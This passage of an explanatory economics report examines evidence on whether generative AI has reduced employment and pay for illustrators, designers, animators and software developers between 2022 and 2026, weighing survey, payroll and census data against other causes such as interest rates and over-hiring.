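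The overall figure of 46 percent depends partly on the mix of respondents. Of those who said they belonged to a marginalised group, 60 percent had lost work to AI, compared with 36 percent of the others. Together, these figures imply that about 42 percent of respondents placed themselves in such a group. If 20 percent of all illustrators belong to such a group, the same rates would give an overall figure of about 41 percent.

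The rise of 14 percentage points since 2025 also calls for caution, because respondents to the later survey may have been more worried about AI. That survey used a non-random sample of 549, while the 2025 figure seems to come from a survey of about 5,000 people. Chance could hardly explain the rise, since a random sample of 549 would have a margin of error of about four points.

The question also covered whether respondents had *ever* lost work to AI, and that answer can't change from yes to no. In an unchanging group of illustrators, the percentage would therefore keep rising even if losses were slowing down. If the two surveys reached comparable people, about a fifth of those who had not lost work to AI by 2025 did so over the following year.

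In an older survey, from January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, asked its 12,500 members and other authors about AI. It received nearly 800 responses, according to downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators* (2024). European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 26 percent of the illustrators who responded had already lost work to generative AI. At most about 6 percent of the members answered, and only some of them were illustrators. The rise from 26 to 32 to 46 percent is therefore good evidence that more illustrators have lost work to AI, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of the increase.

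"Lost work" can mean anything from one cancelled sketch to a year without clients. It can also include commissions that would never have existed, as when a small café generates a poster it could not have afforded to commission. But illustrators can't report losses they don't know about, and they usually don't hear from clients who used AI without asking them for a quote.

The share of people who have lost work to AI is a poor guide to changes in income. The Association of Photographers, another British body, received answers from about 600 of its 3,000 members, and 58 percent of them had lost work to generative AI. Yet respondents also reported that their income had risen by 10 percent in a year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Commissions were falling at the same time, so the photographers may have been charging more for those that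 remained.

The evidence on illustrators' incomes is mixed too. The Daily Cartoonist (2025) summarised a survey of 1,500 illustrators by the website Hireillo, in which median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in the US and UK but fell for part-timers. This seems to conflict with the British survey of 2026, in which most respondents were earning less. The surveys had different dates and respondents, but the full-time median could also have risen because poorly paid illustrators went part-time. Suppose five full-time illustrators earn £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000. If the lowest-paid one takes a job in a shop and draws only at weekends, the median for full-timers rises from £30,000 to £35,000, although nobody earns more from illustration. Hireillo did find that more illustrators were supplementing their income with work outside the field. The Association of Illustrators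 warned against blaming AI for all of the decline, because a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets had also reduced illustrators' earnings.

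## Creative employment in payroll and census data, 2022 to 2026

Freelancers lost commissions soon after image generators appeared, but about four in five graphic designers in the United States are employees. The official employer survey counted 197,830 of these employees in May 2025, 7.7 percent fewer than a year earlier. It also counted a third fewer animators than in 2023. Film, publishing and broadcasting companies have cut jobs of all kinds over the same period, and researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

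### Designers, animators and illustrators in the official counts

The national number of graphic designers, including the self-employed, fell 2 percent in the official projections, from 270,900 in 2022 (O*NET's *Arkansas Employment Trends*) to 265,900 in 2024 (O*NET's *Wisconsin Employment Trends*). The employer survey already has a figure for 2025, and Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026) compiles the survey's latest results. Adobe sells design software, but the figures come from the government.

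| Employees | May 2020 | May 2023 | May 2024 | May 2025 | Median pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 201,440 | 212,720 | 214,260 | 197,830 | $62,960 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 26,460 | 29,940 | – | 19,970 | $102,030 |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | – | 10,910 | – | 11,220 | $55,490 |

Sampling error can't explain the fall in the number of designers, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics gave its May 2023 estimate a standard error of only 0.7 percent. The true fall may even be larger than 7.7 percent, because each estimate pools six half-yearly survey rounds. For the May 2025 estimate, the bureau replaced the November 2021 and May 2022 rounds used in the May 2024 estimate with rounds from November 2024 and May 2025. If each estimate were a simple average, the two new rounds would have to average about 49,000 fewer designers than the two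 old ones, or 23 percent fewer, to produce the 7.7 percent fall. This is only a rough indication, because the bureau's actual calculation is more complicated and the sampled workplaces change.

Some designers may have changed category without losing their jobs. The government counts people who design websites and apps separately, as "web and digital interface designers", and their median pay is $104,000. Nossi College's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?* argues that the growth in design has moved to this category. The college has an interest in attracting design students, but a new job title and more screen work could move a designer from one category to the other.

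The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* gives a standard error of 5.8 percent for animators. If the 2025 estimate is about as noisy, the fall from 29,940 to 19,970 is nearly five standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. But the employer survey doesn't cover most animators. The Bureau's *Special Effects Artists and Animators*, revised in October 2026, puts the whole occupation at 51,900 jobs in 2025, down 9 percent from 57,100 in 2024. Of the 2025 total, 63 percent were self-employed.

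Illustrators are the hardest to follow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 10,910 employed fine artists in 2023, with a standard error of 8.2 percent, or about 900 people. The increase of 310 by 2025 therefore means nothing. More than half of fine artists are not employees anyway, since the 2024 projections count 26,500 of them. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists* has a total of 53,400 for 2025, but that covers potters and glassblowers too.)

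Pay has moved less than employment. Employed designers' median pay rose from $53,380 in May 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, to $62,960 in May 2025. This 18 percent increase was less than inflation, though pay roughly kept up with prices in the final year. Designers also fell slightly behind other workers in census data, which include the self-employed. Their average pay was $58,544 in 2022, according to Data USA's *Graphic designers*, and $62,031 in 2024, according to Data USA. That is an increase of 6 percent, compared with 8 percent for the average worker.

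Animators did better over the longer period. Their median pay rose 31 percent from May 2020, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at $77,700, to 2025. Individual animators may not have gotten large raises, because the median also rises when studios shed their lowest-paid staff. The median for fine artists fell from $60,560 to $55,490 in the year to May 2025, but Adobe warns against drawing strong conclusions from one year's change in such a small group.

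### Shrinking industries and growing occupations

The losses are much larger when counted by industry. The economics writer Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, found that American creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. He found comparable losses only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no recession now. Film and television lost over 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of that industry's total, and written publishing lost over 70,000. Every digital branch of the arts was losing jobs while live entertainment grew, which Politano called perhaps the clearest evidence of AI's influence.

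That contrast rules out a general fall in Americans' spending on entertainment, which should have hurt concerts and theatres as well. But digital and live work differ in more than their exposure to AI, so offshoring and social media could have produced the same pattern without any AI. Studios can move shooting and editing abroad, while concerts need local crews. People who watch social media instead of television may go to as many concerts as before. Live venues may also still have been recovering from the pandemic in 2022, which would make their later growth look stronger.

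A better test is to compare more and less exposed jobs within the creative sector. *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study by Otis College, an art school in Los Angeles, does this for California. The state's creative industries lost 114,000 jobs between late 2022 and 2025, or 13 percent, and film, television and sound lost 30 percent of theirs. But the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI grew faster than the rest of the state's economy on three measures of exposure. Writers, artists and software developers gained jobs, while actors and dancers lost them. Otis College concluded that AI was not responsible for the losses.

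Politano and Otis College therefore agree that creative industries are shrinking. Otis College also found growth in creative occupations. Both findings can be true because the industry counts include drivers and accountants who work in those industries but miss most graphic designers. Of the 212,720 graphic designers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2023, film companies employed 3,350, or 1.6 percent. Publishers of newspapers, magazines and books employed 5 percent, printers 8 percent, and advertising and public relations firms 11 percent.

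The treatment of self-employment widens the gap. Otis College took its industry figures from unemployment-insurance records, which leave out the self-employed, and its occupation figures from the household survey, which includes them. An animator who is laid off and starts looking for commissions disappears from the industry figures but stays in the occupation figures, even if she finds only half as much work.

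The growth of exposed occupations is weaker evidence against AI displacing artists than it first appears, because the group also includes software developers. If a group of 800 developers and 200 illustrators gained 10 percent more developers and lost 20 percent of its illustrators, it would still grow by 4 percent. Otis College reports that artists gained jobs as well, but household data on small occupations are noisy. The study's methodology also describes these occupation figures as national, although its text presents them as Californian. The government published the 7.7 percent fall in employed designers in May 2026, a month after the study came out.

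### Splitting California's losses into parts

To find out what had caused the losses, Otis College used shift-share analysis, which compares an industry in one state with the same industry nationwide and with the national economy. If the industry starts with E jobs in the state, the change in jobs is

change = E·G + E·(I − G) + E·(S − I)

where G is the growth rate of all US employment, I is the industry's growth rate across the country and S is its growth rate in the state. The first term is the national part, the second the industry part and the third the state part.

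For example, a state might start with 100,000 film jobs. Total US employment then grows by 4 percent, while film jobs fall by 10 percent nationwide and by 25 percent in the state. The national part is a gain of 4,000 jobs. The industry part is a loss of 14,000, because film jobs did 14 points worse than total employment, and the state part is a loss of 15,000, because the state's film jobs did 15 points worse than film jobs nationwide. The three parts add up to the state's loss of 25,000 jobs.

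Otis College attributes half of California's 114,000 lost jobs to industry trends and the other half to conditions in the state. Prices in California are about 11 percent above the national average and housing costs are more than 50 percent above it, so companies have a reason to put lower-paid jobs elsewhere.

Shift-share analysis divides a change in employment into parts, but it can't identify causes. If AI led studios across the country to cut a tenth of their jobs, the whole loss would appear in the industry part, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened to film. Otis College tested whether high costs had pushed Californian companies to replace workers with AI faster than companies elsewhere. In that case, California should have fallen furthest behind the country in the sectors most exposed to AI, and it did not. The test can't detect replacement that happened at the same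 pace everywhere, because the method first subtracts the national trend.

The figure of 57,000 is also hard to reconcile with the study's figures for individual sectors. The largest state-specific losses were 4,500 each in creative goods and among independent artists and managers, 4,100 in fashion and 4,000 in new media. Even if the other five sectors had each lost 4,000, the total would be only 37,100. Perhaps the 57,000 figure compares California with the national creative economy as a whole, while the sector figures compare each Californian sector with the same sector nationally. Because California's film industry is unusually large, a nationwide slump in film would then count as a state-specific loss. In that case, at least about 20,000 of the 57,000 jobs would belong in the industry part, where an effect of AI could be hidden.

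### Pay and hours of the more exposed artists

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compares artistic occupations with each other to avoid mixing artists with other workers. It uses data from 2017 to 2024 and the language-model exposure scores developed by Eloundou et al. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, also by Makridis, gives some of these scores: about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, about 0.50 for art directors, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers.

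His method is an event study, which estimates the link between exposure and an outcome separately for each year. In its usual form, the equation is

log y = a + c + β·x + error

Here y is, for example, the average pay in one occupation in one year, and x is the occupation's exposure. The term a captures what stays the same about that occupation over time, and c captures what affected all artists equally that year. β has a different value each year. If AI lowered pay, β should be close to zero before late 2022 and negative afterwards. A β of −0.1 in 2024 would mean that animators' pay had fallen about 5 percent relative to dancers', because their exposure scores are half a point apart.

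Makridis's estimates for pay were near zero through 2023, and slightly positive in some versions of the analysis. The employment results were mixed, with some versions showing weaker growth in 2023 for the more exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, which includes freelancers, the earnings of more exposed artists rose modestly in 2023 and partly fell back in 2024, while their hours began rising in 2022 and stayed higher. Steady annual earnings could hide some pressure on rates, because pay per hour falls when hours rise and earnings don't. But ChatGPT came out only near the end of 2022, and the recovery from the pandemic may account for part of the increase in hours.

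Makridis stressed the study's high standard errors in an interview for W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT*, and added that it covers only the early days of the technology. With errors that large, an estimate near zero is compatible with either no effect or a moderate loss.

Data that end in 2024 also cover less of the AI period than they seem to, because each estimate in the employer survey pools six rounds. Five of the six rounds in the May 2023 estimate took place before ChatGPT's release, as did three of the six in the May 2024 estimate. ChatGPT is therefore very unlikely to have caused the weak employment growth of 2023, and a drop that began in 2024 would barely show. The fall in employed graphic designers first appeared in the May 2025 estimate, which came too late for this study.

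Two features of the comparison make an effect harder to detect. The exposure scores were built around language models, not image generators, and the low-exposure group includes actors, many of whom were on strike for part of 2023. If the strike reduced that group's work, the exposed artists would look better off than they were.

### Other causes in film, publishing and advertising

Employment in the industries most dependent on copyright began to fall around when ChatGPT was released. *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) compares payroll jobs in film and sound recording, publishing and broadcasting with those in all other industries. Employment in the two groups moved in parallel until late 2022. Over the next two years it fell by an average of 6.0 percent in the copyright industries and rose by 3.9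 percent in the others. Palmedo and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this, and at least in film, the timing fits another event equally well.

That event was the end of the streaming boom. Streaming services had competed by paying for huge numbers of new series, but subscribers' fees did not cover the cost. According to Otis College, the companies then cut production budgets heavily and have made far less since. When a company makes fewer series, it needs fewer people of every kind, including actors and set builders. If studios were replacing staff with AI, the losses should be concentrated among people who work at a computer, such as storyboard artists and editors. The fall in acting jobs therefore suggests that the main cause was fewer productions, though the actors' strike could account for some of the fall.

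The 2023 strikes can't explain much of the rest. Writers and actors stopped work for months and productions shut down, which lowered that year's payroll counts. Both strikes ended that year, so employment should then have recovered, but Politano found that in the summer of 2026 film and television employment reached its lowest level since the 2008 recession.

If American film jobs are moving offshore, film jobs in other countries should increase as American ones disappear, which would not happen if AI were replacing the workers. Figures for the United States alone can't show whether this increase happened.

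The effects of social media are harder to separate from those of AI. Politano describes film and television losing viewers to user-made videos, which increasingly involve AI. Someone who films and edits at home, using AI for the effects, may draw viewers away from a series that employed 200 people. In that case, AI has contributed to the loss of studio jobs even if the studio never used it. Many video makers are self-employed, so the payroll data include the lost studio jobs but omit much of the new work.

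Publishing had been shrinking for decades before generative AI, as readers and advertisers left newspapers and magazines. Only losses beyond that trend could be due to AI. Politano considers the downturns in broadcasting, streaming and graphic design more unusual, because employment there had been steady in prior years.

In advertising, clients have moved their spending from television, radio and print to digital platforms, where advertisements are shorter and cheaper to make, and the big agencies have merged. According to Otis College, these changes began before the AI era. They would reduce the number of designers needed on each campaign, the same effect one would expect from image generators.

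AI use is highest in the industries that are losing jobs. Otis College cites a Census Bureau survey in which 46 percent of publishing firms, 43 percent of film and sound firms and 41 percent of broadcasters used AI, compared with 20 percent of all firms and 19 percent in performing arts and sports. This matches the contrast between digital and live entertainment. But the survey question covers any business function, so the figures don't show how many firms use AI for creative work. Several production studios told Otis College that they used it mainly for email, billing and dealing with suppliers.

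Production cuts explain most of the lost film jobs better than AI does. The cause is less clear for graphic designers, because job losses in film and publishing account for little of their decline. Publishers employed 11,100 designers in May 2023, and film companies employed 3,350. If these designers lost jobs at the same rate as other staff over the four years Politano covers, roughly a quarter in publishing and a third in film, they lost fewer than 4,000 jobs. The employer survey's count of designers fell by 16,430 in a single year. Most of that fall was probably in agencies, print shops, design studios and the marketing departments of ordinary companies. AI is a plausible cause there, but so are tighter marketing budgets and new job titles, and no published study has separated their effects.

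### Changed tasks and job postings

The work has changed even where employment has held up. Otis College interviewed more than 20 people in visual effects, animation, editing and software. They said AI worked well for tasks with a clear right answer, such as erasing stunt wires, logging footage and rotoscoping (cutting a figure out of a shot frame by frame), but badly when a director wanted something specific. The owner of an effects company described a television production on which 15 artists corrected the AI's output, at a cost that cancelled out the savings.

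No interviewee said that AI had replaced an entire role, but one video editor said there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor, despite plenty of talk about new tools. This is close to displacement, but leaving a post empty doesn't involve a layoff, and interviews with employed people leave out the assistant who wasn't hired. Another editor hid their use of AI for fear of seeming expendable. If many people do the same, employers and researchers will underestimate how much of the work AI already does.

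Some evidence on young workers is consistent with this. Palmedo and colleagues compared employment in the copyright industries with the number of job advertisements asking for AI skills in each metropolitan area. Employment among people aged 22 to 24 tended to be lower where there were more of these advertisements, and this link grew stronger after 2022. The relationship was more favourable for mid-career workers. Employers may be hiring people with AI skills instead of beginners, but a correlation across cities can't establish that.

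Makridis found that about one in four artists used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall, and that artists were more likely than others to use it to generate ideas. In a survey of American photography professionals in Adobe's *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026), 58 percent made substantial use of generative AI at the end of the process to remove distracting backgrounds, but only 8 percent used it to set up cameras and lights.

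This research comes from Adobe, which sells generative AI tools to designers and benefits if they believe that their jobs are safe and that employers want AI skills. Its most hopeful result is that US job postings for creative professionals rose by 8 percent, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to about 11,300 in April 2026. However, the first set of postings came from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and the second came from Revelio Labs because Indeed had changed its rules. Differences in how the postings were collected and sorted could easily produce a change of 8 percent.

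The share of postings that asked for AI skills rose from 10 to 15 percent. If these figures are accurate, about 650 of the 800 additional postings asked for AI skills, and demand for other creative staff barely changed. The change of supplier may have affected this share too. Several people Adobe interviewed were making fewer social media posts because their clients had begun to generate their own.

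## The fall in software hiring, 2022 to 2025

US job postings for software developers fell sharply in the same years that coding assistants spread, but the fall began before ChatGPT was released. Software postings on the job site Indeed peaked on 28 February 2022, at 2.3 times their level just before the pandemic. Pallás (2026), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, calculated from Indeed's public data that postings had already dropped 39 percent when OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months later, and that this drop made up 53 percent of the total fall.

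The 53 percent is a share of the index points lost, so it gives more weight to the early months, when postings were high. If February 2020 is 100, Pallás's figures imply a drop from about 230 to 140 before ChatGPT and from 140 to about 60 after it. The later drop is smaller in points but larger in percentage terms, at about 57 percent. Postings were already falling when ChatGPT came out, so it can't have started the fall, but AI may have deepened it.

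Much of the later drop happened quickly, while few companies were making much use of generative AI. In July 2023 software job postings were 60 percent lower than a year earlier and below their pre-pandemic level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. They were still 31.8 percent below that level in January 2026 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026), although a recovery had begun in 2025.

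Employment fell much less than postings. Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025) cites official figures showing that employment in computer and mathematical occupations fell 2 percent in 2024 but was still 19 percent higher than in 2019. Total US employment grew 2.4 percent over the same five years. In computer systems design, the industry that employs the most programmers and developers, employment peaked in March 2023 and had fallen only 5 percent by September 2026, according to Pallás. Companies mostly stopped hiring and kept the staff they had, which hurt people looking for a first job much more than those who already had one.

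### Programmers down 27.5 percent, developers down 0.3 percent

*Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that the number of programmers in the household survey had fallen 27.5 percent in about two years, to its lowest level since 1980. Headlines that spring compared this with a fall of only 0.3 percent among software developers. The contrast suggested that AI was replacing people who write software but not those who design it.

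The fall among programmers is probably real. Rogelberg put their number at about half of its dot-com peak of more than 700,000, or roughly 350,000, which implies about 480,000 two years earlier. That fall of about 130,000 is large compared with the standard error of 34,000 to 40,000 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' formula gives for monthly counts of that size, and the reported figures are 12-month averages, which are steadier. Some of the decline would have happened without AI. Between 2000 and 2007 the number of full-time programmers fell by about 5 percent a year, and at that pace the occupation would have lost 10 percent in two years.

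But the contrast with developers is weak evidence about which kind of work AI replaces. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) concluded from developers' descriptions of their own duties that most of them are hands-on coders too. If some programmers were only reclassified as developers, the 27.5 percent figure exaggerates programmers' losses, and the 0.3 percent figure hides losses among existing developers. Combining the two groups avoids this problem. Together they lost about 140,000 of some 2.7 million jobs, or 5 percent.

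Developer employment had been growing fast, so a standstill is also a sharp change. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used the household survey to track a broader group of occupations in which programming is an important skill. Employment in this group grew 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT's release and about 1 percent a year afterwards.

To find out whether coders had simply worked in the wrong industries, Crane and Soto split the growth of the occupation, g, into two parts:

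g = Σ sᵢ(cᵢ − gᵢ) + Σ sᵢgᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of coders who work in industry i, cᵢ is the growth of coder employment in that industry, and gᵢ is the growth of the industry's total employment. The second sum is how fast coder employment would have grown if every industry had kept the same proportion of coders. The first sum is the remaining growth, which is specific to the occupation. For example, if an industry's total employment grows by 4 percent and its coder employment by 1 percent, the occupation-specific part is −3 percentage points.

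Crane and Soto used a slightly modified version of the second sum as their baseline. They found that since ChatGPT's release, coder employment had grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than industry trends could explain. Over three years, this adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer coder jobs. They don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, since many of the people who would have held them will have found other work and AI may have created demand elsewhere. The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When they made the group a quarter larger or smaller, about half of their results lost statistical significance.

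### Five possible causes

Over-hiring during the pandemic fits the timing of the slump well. Employment in the software industry grew 8.8 percent a year before the pandemic, 10.4 percent a year from early 2020 to October 2022, and then hardly at all. By 2025, employment in the industries that rely most on coders was about where Crane and Soto would have expected from its earlier growth. Over-hiring can also explain why job postings fell below their 2020 level, because a company with too many developers can go years without advertising for more. But its effect should weaken each year as people leave and the surplus disappears.

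The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates on 16 March 2022, about two weeks after postings peaked, and took them from almost zero to 5.33 percent in a year and a half. Software is sensitive to interest rates because companies pay developers now for products that earn money later. A product that will bring in $1 million in five years is worth about $996,000 today at an interest rate of 0.08 percent, but only about $771,000 at 5.33 percent. Regional data also suggest that general economic conditions mattered. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, tech postings in early 2025 were 28 percent below their pre-pandemic level in Austin, where other postings had risen 11 percent, and 51 percent below it in Boston, where other postings had fallen 8 percent.

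A change to Section 174 of the US tax code took effect in the same year. Companies had been able to deduct research costs, which usually include developers' salaries, as soon as they paid them. From 2022 they had to spread the deduction over five years. Under the old rule, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers had no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct at most a fifth of the cost in the first year, so it owed tax on at least $800,000 it had already spent. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025. The timing matches the slump, but the research Crane and Soto cite is divided on whether the rule reduced research spending, and neither of the studies they discuss measured hiring.

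Offshoring is the explanation with the least evidence. Remote work made it easier to hire developers abroad from 2020 onwards, so the timing is plausible. But US job postings and payroll data can't show whether the missing jobs moved abroad.

AI is a more plausible cause of the weak hiring in the later years than of the initial fall. GitHub began selling Copilot in June 2022, when postings had already been falling for months. If AI had been replacing more developers each year, tech postings should have kept falling relative to postings for work that AI affects little, such as nursing and construction. But the Indeed Hiring Lab found that the ratio between the two held fairly steady from late 2023 to mid-2025. It added that AI could still have prevented a rebound. Crane and Soto point out that companies can also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, so AI could reduce hiring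 before it makes anyone more productive.

### "Canaries in the Coal Mine?"

If AI is replacing beginners' work specifically, total employment could look healthy while young people can't find jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this pattern in records from ADP, which processes the wages of more than 26 million US workers. They first released the study in August 2025, and their latest revision, from August 2026, covers data up to June 2026.

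Their main sample covers firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divided workers into six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. Software developers and computer programmers are in the most exposed group. Graphic designers are in the second most exposed, along with lawyers and sales managers.

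Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose 10 percent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise this as a shortfall:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed ones. It fell 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grew 10 percent in the others, so the 19 percent isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Workers over 25 had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose 6 percent.

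The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left these jobs fell. Employment fell most where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to hand over whole tasks, rather than to learn or to improve their own work. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, but the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in software.

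A firm in trouble might cut young staff in every kind of job, and such firms might happen to employ many people in exposed occupations. To rule this out, the researchers compared exposure groups within the same firm and month. In its usual form, the model is

log E(y) = a + b + c

where y is the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in one exposure group at one firm in one month. The term a captures the usual size of that group at the firm, b captures whatever affected the whole firm that month, and c is the change linked to exposure. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the result of this method, a 16 percent relative decline, their headline figure. It has since become less stable. The table gives the estimates in log points, which are close to percentages at this size.

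| Version | Most exposed fifth | Next fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026, same rules for including firms | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026, looser rules | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

The estimate for the fifth of occupations that includes developers has roughly halved, and under the original rules it could be due to chance. Better matching of job titles to occupations accounts for part of these changes. The 2026 revision instead leads with the simple 19 percent comparison, which requires no modelling choices but doesn't control for other factors.

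Two further checks weaken the result. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for education, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points. The true figure could be near either end, because AI may be replacing the knowledge that colleges teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. The gap between 2022 and 2024 is also only 2 points in census data, compared with 13 in the ADP sample, although both sources show a gap of more than 20 points within professional, information and financial services.

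### Comparing AI users with non-users

Exposure scores don't show whether a firm uses AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) uses US résumés and job postings to identify adopters, which it defines as firms that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI into their work. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms while senior employment kept rising. Slower hiring accounted for most of the difference.

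This agrees with the payroll data, but firms don't adopt AI at random. A company reorganising around a smaller, more experienced staff might advertise for AI specialists as part of the same plan. The firms that adopted AI may also have differed from the rest in other ways, since early 2023 is very soon for AI to have replaced many juniors.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found the opposite in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots earned and worked about as much as those who didn't, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects. However, the study compared people who had jobs, so it provides little evidence about graduates who weren't hired. The surveys also date from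 2023 and 2024, before coding agents were widely used, and Danish employers may have reacted differently from American ones.

In its first report, the Budget Lab at Yale looked for disruption across the whole US labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed, and that unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than when computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

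These results are good evidence against mass displacement, but a loss confined to junior developers would be too small to show up in them. Developers make up about 1.4 percent of US employment. If a tenth of them are under 26 and a fifth of those jobs disappear, the loss is about 3 in every 10,000 US jobs.

### Interest rates, remote work and the authors' replies

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, argue that the Stanford researchers have mistaken an ordinary economic shock for the effects of AI. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), they found that employment in occupations exposed to AI began to fall months before ChatGPT's release, and they blame the sharpest rise in interest rates in four decades. Google has an interest in this conclusion because it sells AI, but a brief from Stanford's own economic policy institute, SIEPR,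 also questions the timing, calling it "somewhat surprising" because AI models could do so little in 2022.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conceded in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that other factors probably caused at least some of the earlier decline, because with controls for firm-level shocks the decline became significant only in 2024. They did not accept that interest rates explain the rest. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction work, tend to be the least exposed to AI, and controlling for this sensitivity in their 2026 revision left the gap unchanged at 18 points. The gap also kept growing after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

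The control for interest rates is weaker than it sounds because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly through industries that make goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. For example, it may miss the effect on office workers when a start-up loses its funding.

They also answered the argument that exposed occupations were only returning to normal after a pandemic boom. By November 2022, these occupations had already lost their gains from the boom relative to the least exposed ones. A correction should have stopped there, but young workers' employment then fell to about 17 points below its old relative level.

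Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause. New staff learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, which makes beginners less valuable, and many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found in online profiles and job postings that remote work, not AI, accounted for the fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on the ADP data and got the opposite result. In Britain, *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) found that vacancies had shifted away from exposed occupations since 2022, but the link between exposure and vacancies disappeared after allowing for remote work. The result seems to depend on the data set, and nobody has yet explained why.

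### Junior developers

Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as quoted by Pallás, reports that the number of employed developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024, while the number of older developers grew. The similarity to the 19 percent shortfall is a coincidence, since that figure is a comparison across hundreds of occupations, not an actual fall in one.

The shortfall among young workers in general barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations. Tech over-hiring and the tax rule therefore can't explain the broader shortfall, because they should have had little effect on receptionists or accounting clerks. But they could still explain much of the shortfall among young developers, who worked in the industry that had over-hired and that the tax rule affected most.

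Any long hiring slowdown would reduce the number of young developers more than the number of older ones, so the difference between the two groups isn't proof of AI's influence either. Suppose a company employs ten developers at each age from 22 to 25 and hires ten 22-year-olds a year. If it starts hiring only five a year, it will have 20 developers in that age group after four years instead of 40, without dismissing anybody. The number of older developers will hardly fall. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms cut hiring more for young people in jobs exposed to AI than for those in other jobs.

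It is well established that companies hired far fewer junior developers after 2022, and that experienced developers did much better. The evidence that AI contributed is weaker but has grown since 2024. Young workers' losses in jobs exposed to AI continued after interest rates had peaked. In Crane and Soto's separate data, the gap between coders and their industries widened mainly from mid-2024, when AI tools were much better than in 2022. But their test for a break in the trend placed it in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. AI probably accounts for some of the missing junior jobs, but no study has separated its effect from those of over-hiring, interest rates, taxes and remote work.

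## Coding agents and software jobs, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a research preview of Claude Code, a coding agent: an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. Over the following year, the heads of AI companies forecast how much code AI would write and how many office workers would lose their jobs, two predictions that are easy to confuse. AI came to write most of the code at Anthropic about a year later than its chief executive had predicted. The number of software developers in the United States has not fallen.

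### Amodei's 90 percent

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast about code on 10 March 2025, in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months (by September 2025 at the latest), and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (by March 2026).

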